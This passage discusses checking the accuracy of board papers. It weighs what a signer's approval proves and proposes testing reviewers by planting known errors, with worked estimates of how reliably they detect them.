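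These objections are strongest against a signature alone, and much weaker if the signer has the source, enough time and the power to delay publication. A company could also record how many figures the signer checked and what they changed, though a record with no corrections could mean either that the drafts were accurate or that nobody looked closely.

COSO recommends reviewing how well people carry out controls and suggests simulated attacks as one way to test a system. A company could apply the same idea to board papers by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they caught 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50–70%. Someone would need to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers missed before the papers reached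 the board.
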